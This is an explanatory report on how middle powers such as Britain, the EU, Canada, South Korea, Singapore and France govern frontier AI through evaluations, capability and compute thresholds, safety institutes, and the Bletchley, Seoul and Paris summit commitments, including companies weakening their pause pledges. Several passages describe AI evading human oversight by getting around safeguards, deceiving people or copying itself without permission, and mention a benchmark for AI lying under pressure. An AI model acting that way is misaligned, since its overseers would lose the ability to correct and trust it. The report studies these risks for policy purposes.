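# Why middle powers prefer testing and capability thresholds to bans on frontier AI

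## What is an evaluation-based trigger, and which states are middle powers?

An evaluation-based trigger is a rule under which a test result on an AI model sets off a consequence fixed in advance. Companies and governments have developed such rules mainly for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. The rules mostly concern a few severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, offensive hacking and AI that escapes human control. Between 2023 and 2026, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Canada, South Korea, Singapore and France relied largely on tests, thresholds and public testing bodies to deal with these dangers, and none of them banned frontier AI development.

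The idea took its present shape in 2023. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) urged AI companies to publish "if-then" commitments, which name the safety measures a company will take if it finds particular dangerous capabilities in its models. It also asked governments to be ready to halt development if capabilities became worrying. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped with the early versions, set out the general form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain protections in place, and it delays release or further development if it needs time to build them. A company can adopt such a rule voluntarily, or a regulator can enforce it.

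### The three parts of a trigger

An evaluation-based trigger consists of a measurement, a threshold and a consequence. The measurement is an evaluation, a structured test of what an AI model can do. The threshold is the level of the result at which the consequence is supposed to follow, and the consequence depends on somebody having the power to bring it about. A government can measure a capability without having set a threshold, and it can set a threshold without being able to stop anything, though people who talk about "testing AI" tend to blur these parts together.

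In a hypothetical test, a public body gives sixty people with no laboratory training two weeks to complete a series of tasks with a harmless microbe. The tasks resemble the hardest steps in making a biological weapon. Thirty participants may consult a new AI model, while the other thirty have only textbooks and a search engine. Twelve people with the model finish, compared with five without it. The body had decided beforehand to treat a model as dangerous if its users finished at least twice as often as the others, so this model is over the threshold.

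The same test with sixty participants can have different consequences, depending on the rule. If the rule requires a published report, the body publishes its results and the developer can release the model immediately. If it requires safeguards, the developer must first, for example, add filters that block questions about weapons and protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. If it requires a halt, the developer stops training the model or keeps it off the market until a further condition is met.

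The rules that companies set for themselves cover the same range. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments commissioned after the first AI summit, compares the safety frameworks of twelve developers. At its lowest risk scores, the chipmaker NVIDIA requires engineers to do little more than document the results. OpenAI requires safeguards and security controls at its "High" level, and at "Critical" it requires a halt to further development until the protections meet a stricter standard. Meta's framework rules out release at "High" and stops development at "Critical". Naver, a South Korean company, commits not to deploy any system it rates as high risk.

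The natural measure for a threshold would be risk, meaning the probability of a given harm, but risk is hard to estimate. The chance that a model leads to an attack depends on the model and also on how many people want to carry one out, what else they can get hold of and how well the safeguards work. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) therefore treats capability as a proxy for risk that is imperfect but easier to evaluate. Even a capability test only approximates the danger, since nobody can let volunteers release a real weapon. Karnofsky proposes a buffer to deal with this. Most tests give the model an easier task than the one that causes concern, so the rule can take effect when a model comes near the dangerous level, before anyone has shown that it has reached it.

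### Tripwires and default prohibitions

Karnofsky calls the dangerous capability in such a rule a tripwire. Development goes ahead until a test shows a danger. A default prohibition, by contrast, applies from the first day and ends only if stated conditions hold. The best-known example is a one-sentence statement of October 2025, which appears in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. A developer could not meet the public-support condition by passing a test.

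*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposed a case-by-case version of the trigger, in which developers of high-risk AI would have to show a regulator that their work keeps specified risks below a set level. For biological weapons, it gave 1 in 100,000 as an illustration. The proposal is modeled on nuclear power, where reactor designers must show that core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years.

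A default prohibition places the burden of proof on the developer, while a tripwire places it on whoever runs the tests. In *Taking control*, Miotti (2023) objected to the early company frameworks because they presumed that frontier AI was safe until auditors proved otherwise, whereas companies in high-risk industries are normally expected to prove safety first.

The difference between a tripwire and a default prohibition matters most when the evidence is weak. Suppose eight people with the model had finished in the invented test, against five without it. In groups of thirty, that gap could easily be chance. The tripwire would let the developer proceed because nobody has shown a danger, while a default prohibition would keep the developer from proceeding because nobody has shown safety. Unclear results are to be expected because the evaluation of dangerous capabilities is a young science,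 so the choice of who loses when a result is unclear may well matter more than the exact position of the threshold.

In practice the approaches are less distinct than this. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers put stronger safeguards on new models because they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold. Those developers chose to take on part of the burden themselves. A tripwire can also lead to a halt as complete as a ban. Karnofsky's version would forbid a developer from even storing a model with the tripwire capability if the developer could not protect the weights.

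An evaluation-based trigger offers a political compromise between people who disagree about the future of AI. People who expect dangerous capabilities soon can expect protections soon, while those who think the danger is remote have to accept little more than the cost of testing. The compromise assumes that testing will give warning in time. The treaty proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the plan to wait and pause later because researchers have no reliable way to predict when dangerous capabilities will appear.

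### Why regulators count computation

Regulators can test a model's capabilities only after the developer has paid to train it. The tests are also slow and expensive, and no authority can run them on every model. Regulators therefore wanted a cheap way to decide which models to examine more closely, and they settled on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

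The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one NVIDIA A100, a chip widely used for AI at the time, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that speed, about a thousand of these chips would take a year to reach the EU threshold.

Heim and Koessler give several reasons for preferring compute to other measures. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. A developer can estimate the figure before training begins, and the data center's owner can check it without learning the developer's secrets. Because compute costs money, a high threshold also spares small firms. But Heim and Koessler want to use compute only as a first filter, to identify models that need a regulator's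 attention. They say capability tests should then help determine which protections those models need.

Training compute was a crude proxy for capability from the start and has become cruder. Heim and Koessler noted that improvements made after the main training run could raise capability by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Newer models also gain capability from compute used at run time, when they reason at length or try a problem many times. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that uses more compute when it runs. Ansari still regards the thresholds as a useful pre-screen. The European Commission similarly used compute in its July 2025 guidelines to help decide which models count as general-purpose, while conceding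 that it is an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", as the law firm Slaughter and May reported in *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

Like a capability threshold, a compute threshold can trigger different consequences. In the EU, crossing the threshold brings duties to notify, test and reduce risks. Miotti proposed a threshold of 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU figure, above which governments would prohibit development outside a single international project.

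### Safety institutes

An evaluation-based trigger requires someone to test the models. A safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain provided the template when it turned a government taskforce, announced in April 2023, into the AI Safety Institute that November. The government has since renamed it the AI Security Institute. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared it with the institutes that the United States and Japan set up soon afterwards. All three were technical government bodies with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI, and none had regulatory powers. Their work centered on evaluations but also included research, help with technical standards, and cooperation with other countries and with industry.

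Other governments adapted the pattern. Canada announced an institute with C$50 million, Singapore gave the role to its existing Digital Trust Centre, and France created a center for AI evaluation. The EU's AI Office has a safety unit and evaluates models, but unlike these institutes, it is also a regulator, responsible for applying the EU's AI law. An ordinary institute can run the sixty-person test and advise on where the threshold should lie, but it cannot impose the consequence.

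### Which states count as middle powers

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is. Older definitions weigh armed forces, regional influence and conduct in international bodies. A narrower definition has come into use for AI, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) makes it precise. An AI middle power hosts no frontier developer, so it cannot regulate models at the point of development. But its market, regional influence or rules give it some leverage over how companies deploy their models and what they must demonstrate. The United States and China fall outside the group because they host the leading developers. The twenty jurisdictions in the study range from France to Kenya and include all six governments named at the outset.

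Schwab and colleagues again use training computation to decide which jurisdictions host a frontier developer. A jurisdiction qualifies as a middle power if, according to outside estimates, no developer headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations by July 30, 2026.

Singapore easily qualifies as a middle power. South Korea has an AI model industry, but it is much smaller than those of the leading countries. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites the Korean science ministry's count of eight notable Korean models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China, and judges that Korean models do not match the best.

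Schwab and colleagues call France and Canada boundary cases. Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto both train and release general-purpose models, but their estimated compute falls below the threshold. Mistral's independence is also limited by what Brookings describes as a growing reliance on NVIDIA for hardware and on Microsoft for financing and customers. The two companies may not stay below the threshold for long. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold each year, and at that rate a company that stays three years behind the leaders will still pass any fixed threshold three years after they do. France could then stop being classified as a middle power even if Mistral were no closer to the leaders.

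Britain is harder to classify. Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading developers, has its headquarters in London but belongs to Alphabet, a Californian company. Schwab and colleagues include the United Kingdom among their middle powers, which makes sense if the American parent counts as the developer, since Alphabet controls DeepMind and makes the final decisions about its money and chips. But they describe middle powers as states facing companies they can neither license nor tax, and this fits Britain less well than Singapore because Britain has a frontier laboratory subject to its own law.

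The EU often acts like a state for this purpose, though it isn't one. It writes binding law for a market of 27 countries, and Brookings treats Europe as a single partner alongside Japan and South Korea. France therefore counts both on its own and as part of the EU. It has its own evaluation center and diplomacy, but Schwab and colleagues found no binding national law on general-purpose AI, so the obligations that apply there come from the EU.

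These governments met the United States, China and the leading companies at a series of international summits:

- November 2023, Bletchley Park, United Kingdom: the AI Safety Summit, which produced a declaration on the risks of frontier AI.
- May 2024, Seoul, South Korea: the AI Seoul Summit, where 16 developers promised to publish safety frameworks.
- February 2025, Paris, France: the AI Action Summit, which gave more room to innovation and economic opportunity.
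- 2026, New Delhi, India: the India AI Impact Summit, the first of the series in a developing country.

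## What did governments promise about thresholds at Bletchley Park and Seoul?

Governments signed four texts on frontier AI at Bletchley Park and Seoul: the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, and the Seoul Declaration, Statement of Intent and Ministerial Statement of May 2024. The United Kingdom, the European Union, Canada, South Korea, Singapore and France signed all four. They promised to study dangerous capabilities, build up public testing and, at Seoul, help work out where the thresholds should lie. They did not promise to stop a model that crossed a threshold. Sixteen AI companies made that promise in a separate, voluntary document that the British and South Korean governments announced at the Seoul summit.

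### The Bletchley Declaration

The EU and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. New Zealand joined a year later. China did not sign any of the Seoul texts.

The Bletchley Declaration warns that people could deliberately misuse frontier AI and that developers could fail to keep it in line with human intentions. It expresses particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and adds that frontier AI could make disinformation worse. It says there is potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", which is strong language for a text that both the United States and China accepted.

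The Bletchley Declaration says that companies building unusually powerful AI systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which they should meet through testing, evaluations and other suitable measures. It encourages them to be open about their plans to measure, monitor and reduce harmful capabilities, as far as the context allows, but lets each company decide how far that is. The word "threshold" does not appear in the Declaration. Governments agreed that somebody should measure dangerous capabilities, but the text does not discuss what level would be too high or what should happen if a system reached it.

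The governments also said they would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop policies based on it, including metrics for evaluations, tools for safety testing and expertise in the public sector. But they recognized the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach and expected national policies to differ. The EU, which was then finishing a binding AI law, and Britain, which wasn't planning one, could therefore both sign without changing their plans.

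The Bletchley summit also led to a scientific report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. British ministers told the UK Parliament that Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of modern AI, would lead this "State of the Science" report. An interim version came out shortly before the Seoul summit as the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. Now called the *International AI Safety Report*, it gives governments a common body of evidence to argue from but has no authority to set a threshold.

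### What the ministers wrote at Seoul

Governments first included thresholds in their texts six months later. On May 21, 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to the Seoul Declaration, in which they supported creating safety institutes. In the attached Statement of Intent, they promised to cooperate on safety science and develop an international network for it. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed the longer Ministerial Statement, which contains the passage on thresholds. All three texts are in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

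China's representatives joined the discussions in Seoul, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*, but China did not sign the Statement. Any threshold that came out of it would therefore have lacked the backing of one of the two countries with leading developers.

In the Ministerial Statement, the ministers acknowledged that they had a role in working with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds at which the risks from frontier AI "would be severe without appropriate mitigations". They gave two examples of capabilities that could pose such risks. One was the ability to "meaningfully assist" non-state actors in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. The other was the ability to evade human oversight, for example by getting around safeguards, deceiving people, or copying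 and adapting itself without human permission.

The ministers gave no figure that a tester could use to decide whether an AI model provides meaningful assistance. In the hypothetical trial of laboratory novices, twelve people finished with the AI model and five without it. A tester could judge that result only against a figure, such as the doubling that the testing body chose beforehand. For models that act with a high degree of independence, the ministers said they first needed more data.

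The phrase "without appropriate mitigations" refers to what the model could do with no safeguards. Suppose the developer adds filters that block questions about weapons, and in a repeat of the trial only six people with the model finish. The unfiltered model still exceeds the kind of threshold the ministers described, but the filtered one may be safe enough to sell. Such a threshold identifies models that need safeguards, but does not settle whether there are models that nobody should build or release.

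The Statement comes closest to a commitment at its end, where the ministers set out a plan to identify thresholds and define the dangerous capabilities, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit of February 2025. That summit ended without agreed thresholds. The British press release had made the plan sound firmer, describing countries as agreeing for the first time to develop "shared risk thresholds".

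The ministers also recognized their increasing role in promoting outside evaluations, but only of frontier models "developed in our jurisdictions". That covers most of the leading developers for the United States, Google DeepMind for Britain, and none for Singapore. They recognized a wider role in managing the risks of frontier models that are commercially or publicly available in their countries, which could be useful to a state with a large market. That wording does not clearly cover a model that a company uses internally before selling it.

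### The companies' promise to halt

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on May 21, 2024. Nine were from the United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces the text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

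Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. The company would continue to develop and deploy a model only if it judged that the risk remaining after safeguards would stay below those thresholds. If no safeguards could keep it below them, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

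In the government's press release, Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, said that companies would set thresholds of risk beyond which they would not release their models, and that countries would work together on thresholds where risks become severe. She understated the companies' commitment, which covered development as well as release, but she was right that the companies, not the governments, had promised to stop.

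| | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Frontier AI Safety Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold? | Governments, companies and researchers, through proposals still to come | Each company, with advice from its home government "as appropriate" |
| Who measures? | Open, though governments would promote outside evaluations | Each company, which considers outside tests "as appropriate" |
| What happens above the threshold? | No fixed consequence | Safeguards, or a halt if safeguards are not enough |
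| Who can enforce it? | Nobody | Nobody outside the company |

The Commitments do give governments a role, but mainly "home governments", defined as those of the countries where the companies have their headquarters. Canada, France and South Korea were home to four of the sixteen companies between them, and could expect those companies to consult them. Singapore was home to none. Neither was Britain home to any, because Google DeepMind's parent is American. A company could also consult other "trusted actors", so a British institute could test an American model, but only if the company agreed.

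The companies could also change how they met the commitments as the science developed, provided they explained the changes publicly. This applied to every numbered paragraph, including the one containing the promise to halt. A company that abandoned that promise risked its reputation, but the Commitments set no other penalty.

### How many companies kept the promise?

In February 2025 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found that most of the sixteen companies had not fulfilled every part of their promise by the Paris deadline, including Mistral, Meta and xAI. The Journal of Cyber Policy published the group's press release as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

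Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and helped invent such frameworks, counted twelve published ones in the December 2025 version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Ten came from the original sixteen signatories and two from the newcomers Magic and NVIDIA.

According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, of the eight remaining signatories, IBM summarized its existing practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The other six had published no framework: Mistral, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, and the Chinese companies Zhipu, Minimax and 01.AI. Mistral and Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, still had no public framework as of June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

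Mistral's case is awkward for France, which hosted the summit where the frameworks were due. The index gave the company a failing grade. Mistral replied, in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that the index penalizes companies that release their model weights, since businesses using those models can add their own safety controls. That complaint about the grade may be fair, but Mistral had promised a framework, and Meta published one even though it also released model weights.

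Not every company with a framework had promised to halt development or deployment. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 had both, which the Seoul text seems to require. Cohere had neither, so Naver was the only company based in Canada, France or South Korea with any halt condition in METR's comparison, and that condition covered only deployment.

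The conditions also varied in strength. Microsoft promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk that it could not sufficiently reduce. NVIDIA mentioned only mechanisms to pause development "when necessary". xAI was unusual in giving numbers. It would deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry and was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark for lying under pressure. Outsiders can check xAI's thresholds more easily than NVIDIA's condition, but a precise threshold can still be very lenient, since a model that lied in 49% of the honesty tests would pass.

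### How Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause

Anthropic had published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as the research organization GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under the version in force in 2025, if temporary measures failed, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights, depending on which protection was missing. It would also pause training comparable models until its security was good enough.

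Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on February 24, 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it believes the whole industry should do. Anthropic says the industry-wide measures would keep catastrophic risks reliably low, but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Two promises to delay remain, and both depend on competitors. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that the model's catastrophic risks are contained. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level can make such an argument and its own protections are weaker than theirs. Neither promise applies if Anthropic and two competitors are within a few months of each other and one competitor is careless, because Anthropic then has no clear lead and its competitors are not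 all careful. That situation is quite possible, and the earlier policy would have required a pause in it.

In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Any company can do that without a policy.

Anthropic (2026) said it made the change partly because its thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic also complained that governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness and growth, and it doubted that any company could meet the strictest security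 requirements without government help.

Competition was the other main reason. According to the policy, if one developer stopped while the rest carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. An Anthropic executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as reported in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

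These reasons carry some weight. The earlier policy had led Anthropic to introduce stronger safeguards against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025. That step addressed a lower level of danger, and the company could take it alone without too great a sacrifice. A pause would have required a far greater sacrifice, and its benefit would have depended on what others did. Still, Anthropic's 2026 competitors already existed when it signed the Seoul commitments, which make no exception for competition. Anthropic could answer that it had published its reasons, as the commitments ask of a company that changes its approach. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its word.

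The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios cautions that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Readers can at least check the finding about Anthropic against the company's published policy.

The index also shows who makes the decision inside each company. OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice of their own safety group, but a board committee can overrule them. At Meta, the chief AI officer approves deployments. The institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

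In June 2026, the US Commerce Department stopped a frontier model, Anthropic's Fable 5, within days of its public release. According to the Future of Life Institute, the department ordered the suspension under an export-control directive that cited national security. It was applying American law to an American company. A middle power could have tried to keep the model off its own market, but it had no comparable control over the developer.

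At Seoul, governments offered to help define thresholds but left the companies responsible for halting development. By mid-2026, some of those companies no longer wanted sole responsibility for this. In its new policy, Anthropic recommends that third parties, possibly national regulators, decide whether each frontier developer has made an adequate case for safety. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind expressed support for a pause. According to the institute, all three made their support conditional on other leading companies, including those in the United States and China, stopping at the same time on identical, verifiable terms. They did not specify what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would judge.

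## How did the 2025 Paris summit shift the emphasis to opportunity?

France hosted the Paris summit on February 10 and 11, 2025, and co-chaired it with India. The summit produced none of the threshold proposals that ministers had planned at Seoul, and the signatories of its final statement set no new date for that work. The statement deals mainly with access to AI, innovation, jobs and energy. At the summit, France announced investment plans of €109 billion and the EU announced plans of €200 billion. The American vice-president warned other governments against tightening the rules on US technology companies. Britain and the United States refused to sign the statement.

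### What the Paris statement left out

The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) already covered economic opportunity, with a section on each of the three goals in its title. The statement of the AI Action Summit (2025) in Paris expanded on innovation and inclusivity but reduced safety to one short paragraph.

| Topic | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 |
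|---|---|---|
| Severe risk | Help with chemical or biological weapons; AI that evades human oversight | Neither danger appears; the signatories will keep addressing risks to "information integrity" |
| Thresholds | A plan for proposals before the Paris summit | Nothing |
| Testing | Safety institutes to share evaluation data and work on testing guidelines; outside evaluations of frontier models | Nothing on testing frontier models or on safety institutes |
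| Investment | A role for governments in prioritizing investment, research and training | Better conditions for innovation, without market concentration |
| Access | AI resources for small firms, start-ups and universities | The first priority on the list, with a new platform and incubator for "public interest AI" |
| Energy | Low-power chips and efficient data centers | An observatory of AI's energy use, with the International Energy Agency |
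| Work | Joint efforts to retrain workers | A network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs |

In the paragraph on safety, the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". In diplomatic language, "note" is about the weakest way to mention a commitment. France, Canada, South Korea, Singapore and the EU all signed, nine months after agreeing to the plan for thresholds.

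The signatories did not cancel that plan. The scientific report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley was ready by the same deadline, and some of the companies published their safety frameworks. But the preparations for Paris covered much more than thresholds. According to Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a working group of 29 states, 6 international organizations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil society groups met for seven months to map the whole field of AI governance. Safety frameworks were one item on a list that also included technical standards and ethics guidelines. A group with such a broad task was unlikely to agree on a specific threshold, such as how much help with a biological weapon is too much.

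### The French and European investments

President Emmanuel Macron closed the first day with a speech to investors, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Macron, 2025). He announced €109 billion of private investment in France and urged his audience to choose France and Europe for AI, adding that "this is exactly what this summit is about".

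Electricity was a large part of Macron's pitch. France gets most of its power from nuclear plants and had exported 90 terawatt-hours the year before, so it had plenty to spare for data centers, and the government had already found 35 sites for them. Adapting President Trump's slogan "drill, baby, drill", Macron said investors in France could "plug, baby, plug". He also promised simpler rules and much faster permits, on the model of the rebuilding of Notre-Dame.

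Much of the money was to come from abroad. Daily Sabah reported that the total included €20 billion from Brookfield, a Canadian investment firm, and up to €50 billion from the United Arab Emirates. Together, these could make up almost two-thirds of the €109 billion. The Emirati money was for an AI campus with up to one gigawatt of capacity, which the French presidency expected to be the largest in Europe, according to Fortune (2025). These were still plans, but investors remained interested. A later Euronext list of French investment pledges shows Brookfield raising its pledge to €30 billion and the Japanese company SoftBank planning to spend €45 billion in northern France by 2031.

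On the second day, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, launched InvestAI, a program that aims to raise €200 billion in public and private money. The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) explains that the Commission's own initial share would come out of existing EU programs. The plan included a €20 billion fund for four "gigafactories", computing centers each with around 100,000 of the latest AI chips, where European companies and scientists could train very large models.

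That is a lot of computing power by the standards of the EU's own law. Even 100,000 of the older A100 chips, running at their rated speed, would pass the law's threshold of 10^25 operations in about four days. The EU was therefore planning to help pay for models that its law would presume to pose a systemic risk. The plan was consistent with the law, which allows such models subject to certain duties, but it shows how far the EU was from wanting to ban them.

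### The American warning

On the second day, US Vice-President JD Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He wanted American AI to remain the world standard and said that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also invited other countries to follow the American model.

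For middle powers, the most important passage was about American companies abroad. Vance had heard that some foreign governments were considering "tightening the screws" on them, and said that "America cannot and will not accept that". He gave the EU's rules on online content and personal data as examples of onerous regulation. The threat was credible because Trump had just decided to put tariffs on steel and aluminum from Britain, the EU and elsewhere. Vance also warned against cheap AI from authoritarian states, which DW linked to the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek a month earlier.

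He said his position did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window", according to The Daily Signal (2025), a conservative American outlet. But a country that wanted American companies to pass a test before entering its market now had to consider how the US government might respond.

### Why Britain and the United States did not sign

The two governments apparently had opposite reasons for refusing, as the Law Gazette observed, though the United States did not give any. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British security think tank RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh mentions wide speculation that the Trump administration disliked the language on diversity and inclusion. He also cites a *Times* report that the United States had told the organizers to leave out existential risk, AI's effects on the environment and the United Nations. The final statement omits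 existential risk but refers to the environment and the United Nations several times. If the *Times* was right, the United States got one of its three conditions, which might help explain both its refusal and the omission of existential risk.

The British government said that it agreed with much of the statement. But it complained that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address "harder questions around national security", as reported in BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Twycross (2025), a British minister, gave the same reasons in a letter to a member of the House of Lords five months later, and added that Britain had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. The prime minister's office also denied that Britain was following the American lead, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique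 over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025).

The text does not address national security, which is consistent with the British government's complaint. Still, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was difficult to tell what the government disagreed with. Ministers did not publicly name anything they had wanted to add. Britain had co-chaired the Seoul summit and could have complained that the thresholds were missing, but neither its press statement nor Twycross's letter mentions them. UKAI, a trade association, welcomed the refusal partly because it left room to work closely with American partners.

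### From "Safety" to "Security"

Three days after the summit, at the Munich Security Conference, the British technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* set out the new remit. The institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, but it would continue its work on chemical and biological weapons and on cyberattacks. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office on problems such as fraud and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

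Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. But Birtwistle said he was "deeply concerned", and The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported fears of a move away from safety and towards national security.

The press release did not mention AI that escapes human control, one of the two severe risks in the Seoul text. Kyle (2025) returned to it ten days later in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, writing that the government could not afford to ignore the possibility of risks "from the models themselves". He also said his own department would continue to work on bias, and that he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers released the weights.

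The renaming was a smaller loss for the threshold work than the critics' reaction suggests, because the institute gave up subjects that had little to do with severe risk and apparently kept both dangers that ministers had named at Seoul. But Kyle did not give it the job of setting thresholds or any power to enforce them. The announcement also included an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and scientific research. The government was now a commercial partner of a company whose models its institute tested, which could make an unwelcome test result more awkward.

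### Why did the emphasis change?

French industrial policy is the best-documented explanation for the shift. Macron told investors what the summit was for, and France had chosen a broad agenda well before the US government changed. According to RUSI, France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and widened its focus after taking over as host. The working group met for seven months, so it must have started by about July 2024, four months before Trump won the presidential election.

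Trump's victory may explain the end of the process better than the beginning. Vance's speech and the American refusal to sign clearly came from the new administration. Some of the pressure to leave out existential risk did too, if the *Times* report is correct. Ó hÉigeartaigh sees the summit partly as an adjustment to the new politics in Washington, and admits he underestimated how fast priorities were changing.

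The organizers also wanted to include more countries. In Paris, 58 countries signed, about twice as many as at Seoul, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. The number of African governments signing rose from three to seven, and China joined. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye had signed at Seoul but were missing from the Paris list, as were Britain and the United States.

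But a wider membership did not require governments to drop the thresholds. India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had all signed the Seoul text, which included passages on biological weapons and loss of control. Many governments may have cared more about building up their own countries' capacity. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the United Nations consulted on AI governance before a meeting in July 2026, governments were the only group to put this first. Most of the other groups put safety first.

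There is less evidence that governments had grown tired of talking about safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls that the opening address dismissed existential risk as science fiction, but this shows the host's mood more than the guests'. Britain's decision that same week to focus its institute on the most serious dangers suggests that at least one government had not lost interest. Most likely, France wanted investment and more countries to take part, and after Trump's election there was little American pressure to put safety back on the agenda.

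### For and against the Paris agenda

A defender of the Paris agenda could say that thresholds for biological weapons do little for a country without data centers, or for people who may lose their jobs to AI. These problems already exist, and most of the world's governments have more reason to worry about them than about the internal testing policies of a few American companies. Paris was the first of the summits to discuss AI's energy use, and its signatories warned about market concentration. Another point in the agenda's favor is that China signed at Paris, which it had not done at Seoul.

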